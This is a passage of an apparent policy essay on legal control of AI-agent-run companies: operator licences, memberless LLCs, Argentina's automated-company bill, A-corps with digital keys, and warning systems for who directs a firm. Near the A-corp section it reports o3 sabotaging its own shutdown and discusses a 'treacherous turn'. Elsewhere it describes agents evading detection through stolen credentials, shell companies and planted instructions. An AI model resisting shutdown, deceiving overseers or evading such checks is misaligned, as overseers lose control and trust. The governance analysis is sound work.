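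When software dispatches a battery, the registered operator is still a company, because software cannot register. The company that has agreed to operate the battery registers, whether it is the owner or a contractor with a control room. A software supplier could be the registered operator if it ran the battery from its own control room. A supplier that only licenses a bidding program to the owner would normally be registered as neither owner nor operator, although an update to its program could change what the battery does every five minutes.

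### The invented company under these rules

The table shows how the rules apply in the three cases where the owner does not closely direct the firm, assuming that the British licensing rules are in force, the battery is large enough to register and, as before, the woman holds her shares through a parent company.

| | Case 2: she approves unread, and the agents pursue her aim | Case 3: an outsider changes what the agents pursue | Case 4: the agents pursue an aim nobody gave them |
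|---|---|---|---|
| De facto direction | Owner over purpose, agents over operations | Outsider | Agents |
| Factory, under CERCLA | The invented company, but not its parent | The invented company, and the outsider if he directs the handling of waste | The invented company |
| Trucks, under the 2024 Act | The licensed operator and the self-driving entity | The same two | The same two |
| Battery, under NERC's rules | The registered owner and operator | The same | The same |

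In Case 2, the factory, *Bestfoods* protects an owner who does not direct how the factory handles its waste. Her parent company can read summaries and set budgets without becoming an operator, because those are normal oversight. It might become one if it sent its own engineer to tell the agents where to put the used cutting fluid. This gives her a small incentive to leave the waste to the agents, which is perverse if she would have handled it better. She can still read their reports, since monitoring alone does not make the company an operator.

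The truck rules give her a more direct reason to check what her agents write than any of the company-law tests of control. Suppose the invented company holds the operator's licence and she is its nominated individual, because she is the only human available. The agents prepare a safety return that omits a dozen occasions when trucks stopped in live traffic, and she signs it without reading it. To avoid a conviction, she would have to prove due diligence, which would be difficult when she hadn't opened the document.

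Licensing could also bring more humans into the firm. At Waymo's ratio of one remote assistant to about 43 cars, 200 trucks would need five assistants at any time. Round-the-clock cover would take 21 people working 40 hours a week. The British government has not decided how many vehicles one assistant may support, so the real number could be quite different. The assistants would not drive the trucks. The Department for Transport thinks remote assistance should not be safety-critical, though it has asked whether operators should sometimes be able to drive vehicles remotely at low speed. Still, 21 people who deal with the trucks every day would notice things that one owner with a monthly report would miss.

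**Case 3.** An outsider who makes the agents dump cutting fluid into a stream closely resembles Souter's saboteur. He can be liable without shares, a contract or a board seat, even if the owner has never heard of him. For this one kind of harm, CERCLA identifies the person who directs the factory better than any of the company-law tests does.

Suppose instead that he has the agents switch from tractor parts to weapon parts, and the waste stays the same. *PPG* suggests that he is not an operator. He directs the factory's production, much as the wartime government influenced the production of chromium, but he doesn't direct the operations related to its pollution.

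The truck rules have a similar limit. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses "control" of a vehicle to mean control of its motion. The driving software therefore controls the truck, but the dispatch agent, which decides where the truck goes and what it carries, does not. If the outsider sends every truck to a gun maker and they all drive without fault, the operator has no driving problem to detect.

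The Act would still help an investigator in one respect, because it requires a public register that identifies the self-driving entity for each authorised vehicle. That entity can probably change the driving software, and a list of shareholders would not identify it. The register would not include the supplier of the dispatch agent unless that supplier was also the self-driving entity.

**Case 4.** The rules still identify someone who has to answer for each machine, even though nobody chose what the machines are doing. This helps if the agents' aim makes the machines dangerous in a way that a rule covers. For example, the transport secretary may suspend a vehicle's authorisation while officials investigate a suspicion that it no longer passes the self-driving test, without first finding out who, if anyone, gave the agents their aim. If the agents have settled on an aim that involves safe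 trucks, clean waste and a reliable battery, these rules give no grounds for intervening.

### How much better they fit

Operator rules suit AI-run firms better than company-law control does when the concern is accidents. A regulator worried about a machine can go straight to the party answerable for it, demand evidence that it works safely, and stop it. California did this in November 2026, and Waymo's ownership had little bearing on the case. Three of the company's cars had entered a construction zone, and another had tried to get past a rolling police blockade. Auto Express reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways until the company could show that it had fixed the problems. Waymo then took its cars off freeways in the rest of the country.

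A licence can also require a firm to show that its right of override works in practice. For example, the British regulations could require an operator to demonstrate every year that it can bring all 200 trucks to a safe stop within ten minutes. Company law has no obvious place for such a condition, because a shareholder doesn't need anyone's permission to own shares she can't use.

But a licence holder may direct very little. In February 2005 a charter jet failed to take off from Teterboro airport in New Jersey, crossed a highway and hit a building. The company that supplied the jet and its pilots had no certificate for charter flights and flew under another company's, so that other company was the operator on paper. The US National Transportation Safety Board listed the certificate holder's failure to maintain operational control among the factors that contributed to the accident.

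A firm of good repute could do the same with trucks by collecting licences for a dozen fleets, contracting out the remote operations and leaving the decisions to each customer's agents. The department has asked what restrictions it should put on contracting out, so it knows about the risk. Strict limits would make a licence better evidence of who runs the trucks, but they would also keep out small companies that cannot afford their own control room.

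Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, an official may also require a licensed company to produce for interview an individual who does, or has done, paid work for it. A firm with no staff might have nobody to send except the owner, who could truthfully say that she doesn't know why the trucks went where they did. Searching the firm's computers, which the Act allows with a warrant, would be more useful.

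Like the company-law tests, all of these rules apply only to a person in the legal sense, so they also fail in case 4. An agent can fit Souter's description of an operator almost word for word, by managing a plant's affairs and deciding how it complies with environmental regulations, but the company would still have to pay.

The more serious weakness is that each rule covers one kind of harm. Environmental officials would look at the factory's waste, transport officials at how the trucks drive, and grid officials at how the battery responds. A change from tractor parts to weapon parts might not alter any of these. Other rules do cover weapons. For instance, an American manufacturer of military equipment has to register with the State Department, regardless of who owns it. But the company has to recognise what it is making before it can register, and in cases 3 and 4 the only human who could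 fill in the form believes her factory makes tractor parts.

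## Company forms that let AI agents manage

The invented company still has one human in office, because its owner is also its sole director. Most company law requires a human in such a role but does much less to ensure that this person decides anything. Legal theorists have long asked whether a firm could lawfully operate without one. The question became practical in 2026, when Argentina's government asked Congress to recognise companies that AI agents run without human workers.

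### Companies with nobody in them

*Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) retells the story of the "Personless Corporation", which the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen invented in a 1986 book. An entrepreneur called Rupert Personless and his partners form a company to make widgets. It hires workers, opens factories and sells shares to the public. The founders retire and professional managers take control, much as they did at the Pennsylvania Railroad. Then the company buys back all its shares, dismisses every employee and hands management to computers.

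Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation that had lost all its owners and staff but went on making widgets. He argued that its legal position had hardly changed, since it could still own property and enforce its contracts, and still had to perform them. It even kept supporting political candidates and giving money to local charities. He wanted to show how little a corporation resembles a person, and thought "intelligent machine" was a better comparison.

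Rupert's company could not get quite that far in Delaware, where many large American companies register. A Delaware corporation must keep at least one voting share outstanding when it redeems its shares, and all its directors must be human. The law professor Shawn Bayern therefore looked at the limited liability company (LLC), which has fewer such rules. An LLC protects its owners, called members, from its debts. It needs no board, and its members can arrange its management almost however they like in a contract called the operating agreement.

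In articles published in 2014 and 2015, Bayern argued that this freedom is enough to put software in charge of a legal person:

1. A human forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement, which governs how the company acts.
3. The agreement commits the company to do whatever a particular piece of software decides, within any conditions she cares to add.
4. She withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

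The software is still not a legal person, but the LLC is, and the software decides what the LLC buys, sells and signs. Bayern also observed that the software could then form more LLCs and put other programs in charge of them. If the owner of the invented company did this, her factory, trucks and battery could keep operating under the same agents, and nobody would be entitled to the profits.

Most of the legal doubt concerns step 4. Under a model statute that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argues that this is only a default rule, which the operating agreement can change. If a court disagreed, two LLCs could each become the other's only member, like the two companies in Knobel's example of circular ownership.

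Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, objected in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that the statutes do not support this reading. Bayern replied the next year, in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, that critics underestimate how much freedom modern company statutes give the people who use them. A simpler difficulty is that an operating agreement is an agreement among members, so once the last member has gone, nobody is left to amend or enforce it.

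Bayern's argument from the wording of the statutes is respectable, but courts do not appear to have ruled on the technique. A judge whose first such case involved a company that had hurt someone would have strong reason to find against it. The company would also struggle with paperwork. The US tax authority requires a human "responsible party" for a company's tax number and expects to be told within 60 days if that person changes. A bank trying to identify the company's beneficial owner might not find one.

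A business that nobody owns may need to be given an owner. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines an automated newsletter that continues to publish and collect payments after the record of its owner is lost. He would let ownership of untraceable AI pass to the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody, and would offer bounties where the AI is not worth claiming. The tax office could then bill the new owner. At first, the business would still pursue the aim its software had before, so she would be its owner in name only until she learned how to change that aim.

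### Could a government find one and stop it?

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts Bayern's reading of the law and thinks it is dangerous. He uses "algorithmic entity" for a legal entity with no human controller, and he expects such entities to succeed first in crime, because software is hard to catch, impossible to punish and has no fear of capture. One of his examples is a brokerage for assassins. A company lets the software own property and hold accounts, which it could not easily do otherwise, and gives it a name under which it can deal with people who don't know that no human is behind it. LoPucki's claim that governments could neither detect nor stop these entities depends on four premises.

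His first premise is that algorithms can lawfully have exclusive control of American LLCs and of most kinds of entity in most other countries, so closing one route would leave many others. The doubts about Bayern's fourth step apply here too. But one reliable country would be enough if his second premise holds, that an entity can quickly and easily change the law that governs it by moving its registration.

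That premise is much stronger for an online business than for a factory, because the more a firm depends on heavy equipment, the less it gains from moving its registration. The invented company could move its registration out of Michigan within days, but its milling machines would still be in Michigan, where officials could inspect or seize them. Its trucks would still need a British licence, and its battery would still be on the North American grid.

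LoPucki's third premise is that governments, particularly in the United States, can't tell who controls the entities they charter, and so can't tell which ones have no human controller. When he wrote, most American states let people form companies anonymously. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted domestic companies from the Corporate Transparency Act's reporting rules, so for them this premise is about as strong as it was in 2018. Even with a good beneficial ownership register, governments could detect a company controlled by software only if it had no human to name on the form.

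American states also compete for the fees they earn from registering companies. LoPucki argues that companies that can choose their regulator will choose one that hardly regulates, so a state that banned algorithmic control would lose registrations and achieve nothing. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), who favour companies run by AI, reply in *How to Count AIs* that governments can impose conditions at chokepoints such as access to American markets and to computing power. That seems a good reply for any firm that wants to sell openly in a large country, but it is weaker for criminal businesses, which worried LoPucki most.

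He also assumed that such businesses could soon cover their own costs, partly because algorithms had beaten the best human players at chess and Go. Andon Labs' shops suggest that going from winning games to running a profitable shop was harder than it looked in 2018, though agents have improved quickly since.

### What the human in the boardroom has to do

Delaware requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, so an AI agent cannot sit on the board. Britain requires at least one human director. Neither rule stops the human directors from delegating the work, and Delaware law provides for delegation by letting a board either manage the business itself or direct its management.

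Directors may not delegate so much that they abdicate their role. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), a company had agreed that its chief executive could leave with a large payment if he believed in good faith that the board was interfering unreasonably with his work. A shareholder claimed that the directors had given away their power to manage. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, because the board could still overrule the chief executive, even though it might then have to make the payment.

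On that reasoning, the owner of the invented company has not abdicated either, because she could replace the agents for $3 million. A contract that forbade her to switch them off for ten years would be more doubtful. The court asked whether the board still had formal authority to decide, not how likely it was to use that authority, so nobody would have to show that the stop command works.

A corporation may also be able to get around its human board. Delaware allows a company's founding document, the certificate of incorporation, to give some or all of the board's powers to another "person or persons". An LLC counts as a person, unlike an AI agent. If one of Bayern's LLCs could exercise those powers, software would direct the corporation through it, leaving the human directors with little to do. A court might well refuse to allow this, but the wording leaves room for the argument.

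A human who takes the board seat has real duties. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the best-known warning to directors who approve things unread, the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors of Trans Union had been grossly negligent. They had agreed to sell the company at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk from the chief executive and without studying the merger agreement. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the same court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of an ice cream maker whose products had caused three deaths from listeria. The board had no regular process for hearing about food safety, which the court said could amount to bad faith at a company that made only ice cream.

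Together, these cases require a director to understand the major decisions she approves, set up a way to learn about the firm's most serious risks, and act on the warnings it produces. She does not have to read 20,000 decisions a day. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. It is unclear whether that protection covers a report from an AI agent, because the provision on outside experts refers to a "person".

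These duties have very little force for the owner of the invented company. Directors owe them to the company, and the people who sue over a breach are usually shareholders. She is the only shareholder, so she would have to sue herself. If the company became insolvent, its creditors or a bankruptcy trustee might bring the claim. Even then, since 1986 Delaware has let companies exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith or disloyalty. A neighbour who fears what the factory is making has no claim under these rules.

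Some states have tried to keep AI out more directly. Idaho denied it legal personhood in 2022, North Dakota excluded it from the legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred public bodies from recognising it as a person in 2024. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further by barring AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. A Missouri bill from the same year contained similar bans.

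A ban on AI personhood does not affect Bayern's technique, because it relies on the LLC's legal personhood, not the software's. A ban on holding office would apply to an agent with the title of manager, but not to agents whose proposals a human approves unread. Case 2, in which a human does this and the agents pursue the owner's stated aim, would therefore remain lawful in all of these states.

Reyes noted in 2021 that several other states had changed their company law to accommodate businesses that operate entirely through computer code. Wyoming, for instance, passed a law that year letting an LLC's members leave its management to a smart contract, a program that carries out agreed terms automatically, as long as someone could update it.

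### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government proposed going much further in a bill it sent to Congress on 29 May 2026 to replace the country's 1972 companies law. According to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*, the bill originally defined an "automated company" as one that can pursue its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents, without needing employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires concluded that this text allowed AI agents to replace humans on the board.

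As usual, the company would be a legal person, but its agents would not. The company would be liable with its own assets for harm they caused. Under Article 14, it would also have to declare its automation in its charter and include the word "Automatizada" in its name.

Making the company liable compensates injured people only up to what the company can pay. Suppose an automated haulage company leases its trucks and has $20,000 in the bank. Someone owed $2 million for injuries could recover only 1% of that, unless the company also had insurance or a court held its owners liable.

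Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, told a Senate committee on 24 June that there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The objections concerned liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*).

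President Javier Milei defended the bill in the *Financial Times*, and Yuval Noah Harari, the historian whose Peugeot example came up earlier, attacked it days later. Harari warned that letting AI use corporate personhood would hand it a master key to the financial, economic and political systems. This account comes from CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, which Arbel, Goldstein and Salib wrote to promote their own scheme. They agree with Milei on the principle and partly with Harari on the bill. They point out that the bill makes the company liable, but a victim must first find out which company's agents did the damage, and the bill provides no registry, digital keys or ownership disclosure to help. They also say the naming rule provides a label but no restraint.

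They are right about the missing defendant, but Harari's worry seems to go beyond that. A company that legally bought up power stations and funded political campaigns would owe nobody damages, so a victim's lawyer would have no reason to trace it.

The bill stalled over the winter. Committee debate resumed in August, as Ybarra reported in *Senado* (2026). That month Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, announced a plan to require responsible humans in automated companies. The government had decided to amend the bill after weeks of objections, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026).

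One argument for requiring a human director is that directors do more than make decisions. iProfesional's *¿Puede una empresa dejar sus decisiones en manos de la inteligencia artificial?* argues that they also hold office because the law imposes duties of diligence and loyalty on them, and that a victim needs to know whom to claim against. It proposes that companies name a human for each important decision and make sure someone can always explain why the company made it. A rule that only required companies to name an administrator would be much easier to meet, and it could create the same market for figureheads as Knobel's rule.

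By late September the bill was "resting" in the Senate, according to Ámbito's *El Gobierno avanzó con varias de las modificaciones que propuso en junio* (2026). The government had meanwhile introduced some of its other reforms, such as simpler registration and share capital in cryptocurrency, by administrative resolution. On 30 November it called Congress into an extraordinary session for December, in which legislators may take up the items on the government's list. Ámbito's *Presupuesto 2027, Súper RIGI, ley de Soberanía y más* (2026) and Grupo La Provincia's *Extraordinarias* (2026) both print the eleven items, and the companies bill is not among them. Unless the government adds the bill, the automated company will remain a proposal at the end of 2026.

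### A company with a digital key

In the puzzle that opens Arbel and colleagues' paper, a user lets an AI agent improve a home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI calls because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and the others deny responsibility. The puzzle is to work out how many AI actors were involved and which of them tapped into the contractor's network.

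Arbel and colleagues want two kinds of identification for AI. "Thin" identity connects an AI's action to a human who may have to answer for it. "Thick" identity picks out the AI actor itself, meaning whatever collection of models, copies and subagents pursues one coherent set of goals. They want thick identity because a human owner often can't foresee or prevent what her agents do. When a shop worker commits a crime, the law can punish the worker as well as the shop, because the worker knew the plan and could have dropped it.

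Their solution is the A-corp, short for algorithmic corporation. It is a company that identified humans own and AI agents run. Like any company it can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. What is new is that it can act only through a secure digital certificate:

1. Its founders disclose the beneficial owners, and a public registry records any later change of ownership.
2. The government issues the A-corp a unique digital key.
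3. The human owner gives the key to a high-level AI manager.
4. The manager grants narrower permissions to other agents.
5. A contract, loan or sale counts as the A-corp's act only if it carries the certificate.

In the invented company, the managing agent might let the dispatch agent book trucks but not sell them, and let the pricing agent quote for orders up to $50,000. A steel supplier could check within milliseconds that an order came from an agent with authority to place it, using the same kind of cryptography that bank transfers already depend on. Arbel and colleagues don't think voluntary adoption would be enough, so they would make registration compulsory in high-stakes fields such as finance and healthcare.

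This would settle the thin question reasonably well. Any signed act would lead back to the A-corp and its human owners, who could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. But an agent could still do damage without signing anything, for example by breaking into a network, and the certificate would then help little.

The thick question is harder, and Arbel and colleagues base their answer on scarcity. Whatever an AI agent wants to achieve, it needs money, energy and above all computing power, which A-corps would hold. An agent that controls an A-corp therefore has reason to audit the agents it shares authority with, test new ones, and share authority only with those that have the same goals. A-corps that choose their agents badly will waste their resources and go out of business. In the long run, Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents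 with stable goals, so that the law can influence them by threatening their assets.

The incentive is plausible, but agents may not respond to it well. In Anthropic's shop, for example, the agent Seymour Cash supervised Claudius poorly. Bankruptcy also doesn't reliably eliminate unprofitable firms. Andon Market stays open at a loss because its owner wants to see what happens.

Let A be everything an A-corp stands to lose, including its future business, let p be the chance that it gets caught, and let G be the value of a wrongful act to its goal. A penalty can't take more than A, so the threat of losing assets deters the act only if pA is greater than G. If A is $10 million and p is 0.3 (both invented), the threat can't deter acts worth $3 million or more. Agents that understood this limit would not dump cutting fluid to save $200,000 if the fine were high enough, but they might carry out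 a scheme worth $5 million. The threat applies only to acts that break some law.

### The A-corp in cases 2, 3 and 4

In case 2, the A-corp would make the public record more accurate. Its entry would list the woman as the owner, not the director, and make clear that AI agents manage the business. The entry would not show whether the agents still pursued the aim she gave them. Her possible liability would be the only new reason for her to read their reports.

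Case 3, where an outsider changes what the agents pursue, causes more trouble. If the outsider is a thief who has copied the key, the registry can revoke it and issue another, which is better than changing passwords one at a time. But a developer who changes the managing agent's model never needs the key. The same agent goes on signing orders with the same valid certificate, for the developer's purposes instead of the owner's. The certificate proves that an agent had permission to act and is silent about whom the action benefits. (What a warning system could learn from the pattern of such signatures is a separate question.)

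The problem grows if one developer's model manages many firms. Suppose it runs 500 A-corps with 500 different owners, and an update gives all the A-corps the same new aim. The registry would list 500 companies, but under Arbel and colleagues' own test they would be one actor. They illustrate the test with twins, Anna and Betty, who are each content as long as either gets what she wants. Punishing only one twin achieves nothing, so the law has to treat them as one agent.

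Arbel and colleagues also discuss some evidence that models may care about their copies. In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs, and several models resisted shutdown more when told that no other copy existed. Arbel and colleagues conclude that this is manageable as long as the copies are inside the same A-corp, but copies are in different firms when hundreds of firms buy the same model.

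**Case 4**, where the agents pursue an aim that nobody gave them, is close to what the A-corp is built for. Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp's goals to generally match its AI managers' goals, and don't require them to match the owner's. They accept that training may never produce AI that wants exactly what people want, and would rely on penalties to keep the AI within the law where its aims differ from people's. So an A-corp that moved from tractor parts to weapon parts with all the right permits would be working as designed. Its agents would also be better coordinated than before, which would help a court decide whom to penalise but make an unwanted aim more dangerous.

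An obvious objection is that the agents may be deceptive. Arbel and colleagues rely on the managing agent to detect lies by its subordinates, since it has a strong interest in doing so. They rely on deterrence to control the managing agent itself, arguing that a competent agent will refrain from harm if the penalty would set back its goals. This works only while the agent expects a penalty. Safety researchers worry about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough that it no longer needs to. Such an agent is responding correctly to the incentives, so years of good conduct would be poor evidence of what it would do once it judged a penalty very unlikely.

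The other objection is that people might lose power gradually, with no single act of wrongdoing, as AI-run companies come to own and do more. Harari's complaint is similar. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post argues in reply that AI agents are entering the economy anyway, so the choice is between agents that act anonymously and agents that act under registered names, with assets the law can reach and credentials it can revoke. Humans would also own every A-corp.

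The reply is a convincing case for having a registry, but a weaker guarantee that people would stay in charge, because a right to revoke has the same weakness as the owner's right to dismiss her agents. A government could easily cancel the key of one badly behaved café, but if A-corps supplied half of a country's electricity, cancelling their keys would cause blackouts, and ministers would tolerate a good deal of bad behaviour first.

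### A human company on top

Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, proposes that AI systems run operating companies, each bound to a stated purpose, under a holding company controlled by humans. The holding company would bear ultimate liability, the operating companies would have to work transparently, and the humans could reverse the arrangement. Brensing presents this as a middle course between Bayern, who described what the law might already permit, and LoPucki, who wanted to prevent it.

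Brensing, an independent researcher with the AGI Rights Project, hopes people will cooperate with AI systems as well as control them. A pilot with limited companies in the European Union is still in development, so there are no results yet.

Brensing's structure is formally much like the invented company and its parent, but it differs in who pays and what the operating company may do. Under *Bestfoods*, a parent that takes no part in running a plant is normally not liable for the plant's debts. Brensing's holding company would be liable even then, so its directors would have more reason to check on the agents, as long as the holding company had assets worth losing.

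The fixed purpose matters more for direction. A purpose clause limits the aims agents may pursue, while an A-corp's certificate limits which agents may act. If the operating company exists only to make parts for farm machinery, a switch to weapon parts breaks its own rules, whoever caused it and whether or not any environmental or transport rule applies. An auditor would have grounds to object in cases 3 and 4 without proving whose aim the agents were serving. Argentina has been moving the other way. According to Ámbito, the resolution it adopted in September lets companies combine unrelated activities and lets a simplified type of company state its purpose as any lawful activity. A company with that charter could switch from farm machinery parts to weapon parts without breaching it, if it had the permits.

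Somebody still has to notice the breach, and a vague purpose clause is easy to interpret broadly. For example, a clause that read "precision metal parts" would cover both products.

Separate operating companies might also make the override cheaper to use. Brensing cites a similar plan by Okuno and Okuno (2025), in which one LLC administers an AI model and each use of the model has a legally distinct compartment with its own assets and rules. If the factory, the trucks and the battery were separate companies, the owner could replace the agents in one without stopping the others. Replacing only the trucks' agents might cost her $600,000 instead of $3 million for the whole business, which would give her a financial reason to act on a problem a fifth as large. But each company's auditor would see only one part of the business. The trucks could be carrying goods, as their charter required, while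 the factory made a metal part whose use was obvious only to someone who knew where the trucks were taking it.

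## Whether a warning system should track owners or direction

To cover firms run by AI agents, the staff of a warning system for dangerous buildups would have to decide whether to record who owns each factory, fleet and battery, who directs it, or what it could do.

The closest existing practice concerns AI laboratories. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes warning levels for loss of control over AI, from 0 for normal operation to 5 for a fundamental compromise of the control mechanisms. The institute's exercises in April and June 2025, which simulated an emergency at a leading AI laboratory, showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. Most factory owners would start with less monitoring than such a laboratory has.

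### The case for tracking owners

The main advantage of tracking owners is that land registries, share registers and, in some countries, registers of beneficial owners already record them. These records cover far more firms than inspectors could visit.

These records also stay accurate for a fairly long time. Selling a private company usually takes weeks and produces signed documents. If 5% of firms changed hands each year, a register updated every January would still be correct for at least 95% of them in December.

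Judges know how to use a share register as evidence of ownership. To settle a dispute over who directs a factory, they would need to hear from experts on the agents' software, and each side would hire its own.

Ownership also gives officials someone they can give orders to or sanction. A court can freeze the company's bank account, seize its trucks or order it to stop work without establishing whose aim the agents were pursuing. Operator licences give officials another contact, but only for the machines they cover.

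Ownership is therefore a good guide to whom to contact. To use it as a warning, officials would also have to assume that a dangerous change in what the assets do comes with a change of owner. That assumption holds when someone builds up power by buying assets. For example, a register that traced chains of companies would show that a person had bought control of forty machine shops in a year.

The assumption fails in case 3, where an outsider changes what the agents pursue, and in case 4, where the agents pursue an aim that nobody gave them. Nobody transfers any shares in either case, so a system that tracks owners has nothing new to record.

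### The case for tracking direction

The people a warning system protects care whether a factory makes tractor parts or weapon parts, and whoever has de facto direction of the factory decides that. A change in who directs the factory also comes before a change in what it makes. If officials could detect the first change, they could act before the factory shipped any weapon parts.

Direction is hard to detect. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had been inside part of its systems. According to Elcomsoft, a maker of forensic software, Hugging Face did not then know which model the agent ran on or who was operating it. Five days later OpenAI, the operator, answered both questions. So even a technology company with its own AI-based defences got the answer from the operator. An outsider who was directing a factory and wanted to keep using it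 would have no reason to come forward.

Direction can also change in minutes, because changing an agent's instructions may take no longer than editing a document. An inspector might correctly find on Monday that the owner directs the factory, but anyone with the right password could change that by Tuesday. An outsider could even take over at night, when nobody is there, and restore the owner's instructions by morning.

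Direction is also fairly easy to fake. A nominee shareholder has to sign papers and may risk prosecution, but an owner who wants to look as though she directs her firm only has to log in each morning and overrule an agent now and then. An outsider who actually directs the firm could have the agents make a few bad proposals for her to reject.

### Tracking what the assets could do

A third option is for a warning system to record what a firm's assets can do, whoever owns or directs them. Military intelligence analysts similarly distinguish an opponent's capability from its intention, because a government may need years to build a bomber fleet but can decide to use it overnight.

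Israel's experience in 1973 shows both the value and the cost of this approach. That autumn, Israeli military intelligence saw Egyptian and Syrian forces massing but still thought war unlikely, because it believed Egypt would not attack without better long-range aircraft. It was wrong about Egypt's intentions. But Israel had raised its alert that spring, at considerable expense, and no attack came.

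For the invented company, a capability record would include the size and hardness of the parts its milling machines can cut, the weight its 200 trucks can carry in a day, and the power its battery can deliver. An inspector could check most of this on a visit. To add machines, the company would have to order them and wait for delivery, and the manufacturer would have its own record of the sale.

A factory's capability is a poor guide to whether it is dangerous. A warning system that raised an alarm about every factory able to make weapon parts would flag much of the engineering industry. Capability is more useful for deciding which factories to examine.

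What a plant can produce may change faster than a list of its machines would show. New software may let old machines make parts they could not make before, and in a fast-growing economy the number of machines may rise quickly. If a plant doubled its capacity every year, the record from its last annual inspection would show only about half of its capacity by the day before the next one. Officials would need more frequent evidence, such as equipment sales and electricity use.

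### Signs of direction and how they mislead

Once inspectors have chosen a firm to examine, they still have to work out who directs it. A dated history of changes to the agents' instructions is better evidence than a list of everyone who can change them, because the history shows who used their access and when. Most people on the list will never misuse their access, so treating them all as suspects would implicate an honest developer at every firm that bought its model. The list can also omit the person directing the firm, such as someone who plants instructions in a document the agents read.

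Credential logs show which account gave each command, but not whether someone else was using the account. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that after the July intrusion the company revoked and replaced the affected credentials and advised its users to replace their access tokens. Until a stolen token is revoked, a command sent with it can look exactly like one from its rightful holder. If a thief used the owner's token to redirect the invented company's trucks at two in the morning, the log might show the owner's name.

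Payment for computing is another lead, because AI agents can't run without computing power. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* (2026), soniafpearson calls it the clearest place to start requiring credentials from agents. A jump in a firm's computing bill without any rise in output might mean that its agents had taken on other work. In case 3, however, the owner would probably keep paying the bill while the outsider used her agents. The payer may also be a front. soniafpearson describes shell companies with nothing to seize, and agents that pay a human to open an account for them. Agents could also avoid the check by using stolen credentials or privately owned hardware, so it would mostly catch those that were already fairly law-abiding.

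Unexplained changes in output or orders are closer to what a warning system needs to detect. The steel supplier might notice an unfamiliar alloy, and the electricity company might notice heavier use at night, without relying on reports that the agents write. But healthy firms find new customers and change materials all the time, so a patient outsider's changes could go unnoticed. Suppose the factory's output of tractor parts normally varies by 5% from week to week. An outsider who moved 2% of its capacity to weapon parts each week would finish in 50 weeks, and early on each week's change would look like ordinary variation. Comparing the factory with itself a year earlier would reveal the switch, but in a growing economy thousands of innocent firms would have changed as much.

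An unannounced override test, such as an unexpected order to park ten trucks, is harder to fake, but neither result proves who directs the firm. The trucks may fail to respond because of a forgotten password or a broken connection, or they may obey because an outsider let them.

A better order would harm the suspected outsider's interests. If the inspector suspected that a customer was directing the factory, the owner could order a week's halt to that customer's work, and the inspector could count the parts on the factory floor to see whether the work had stopped. Innocent firms would lose a week's business with a customer, so inspectors could not use this test widely.

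Combining several signs helps only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. The change history, the credential log and the owner's monthly report may all be stored on one host's computers, where one intruder could alter them all. An electricity meter, a supplier's invoices and a count of trucks in the yard are harder to falsify together.

### Identifiers and records of authority

Better records of what agents do would make some of these signs more reliable. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session or one agent working for one user. The ID would contain a unique identifier and attributes such as documentation about the system, a record of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or that the instance created.

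Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a user whose agent runs a telephone scam. The agent creates sub-agents, perhaps through several AI companies, and each sub-agent gives its ID to the telephone service, which stores it with the record of the call. When victims complain, the police follow the links from a sub-agent to the original agent and then to the user. The police might have found the user anyway by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs could save time without making a new kind of investigation possible.

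A warning system could use the same links to find firms that share a director. If steel suppliers recorded the ID of every purchasing agent, an investigator might discover that one parent agent had created the purchasing agents at 200 apparently separate firms, which no share register would show.

The IDs would also help a little when a developer changes a model. Chan and colleagues say that the part of the ID that refers to the system should change if the underlying model does. An inspector could then see that all the factory's agents switched models on the same day, but would still have to find out whether their aim had changed.

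People could get around the scheme by lending IDs, copying one agent's instructions into a new agent, or running agents themselves. A genuine ID can also contain wrong information. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card, which describes the model. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people. They leave tamper protection for the IDs of machines such as self-driving cars to future work, so the company's trucks would need additional safeguards.

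A more ambitious proposal, from November 2026, would record the legal authority behind each agent's acts. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, call it the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. It would work roughly as follows:

1. A registry links each agent to an identified person or company that answers for it.
2. That person or company signs a mandate, partly in machine-readable form, that sets out what the agent may do.
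3. Before each act that the rules cover, software checks the mandate and either allows the act, blocks it or refers it to a human.
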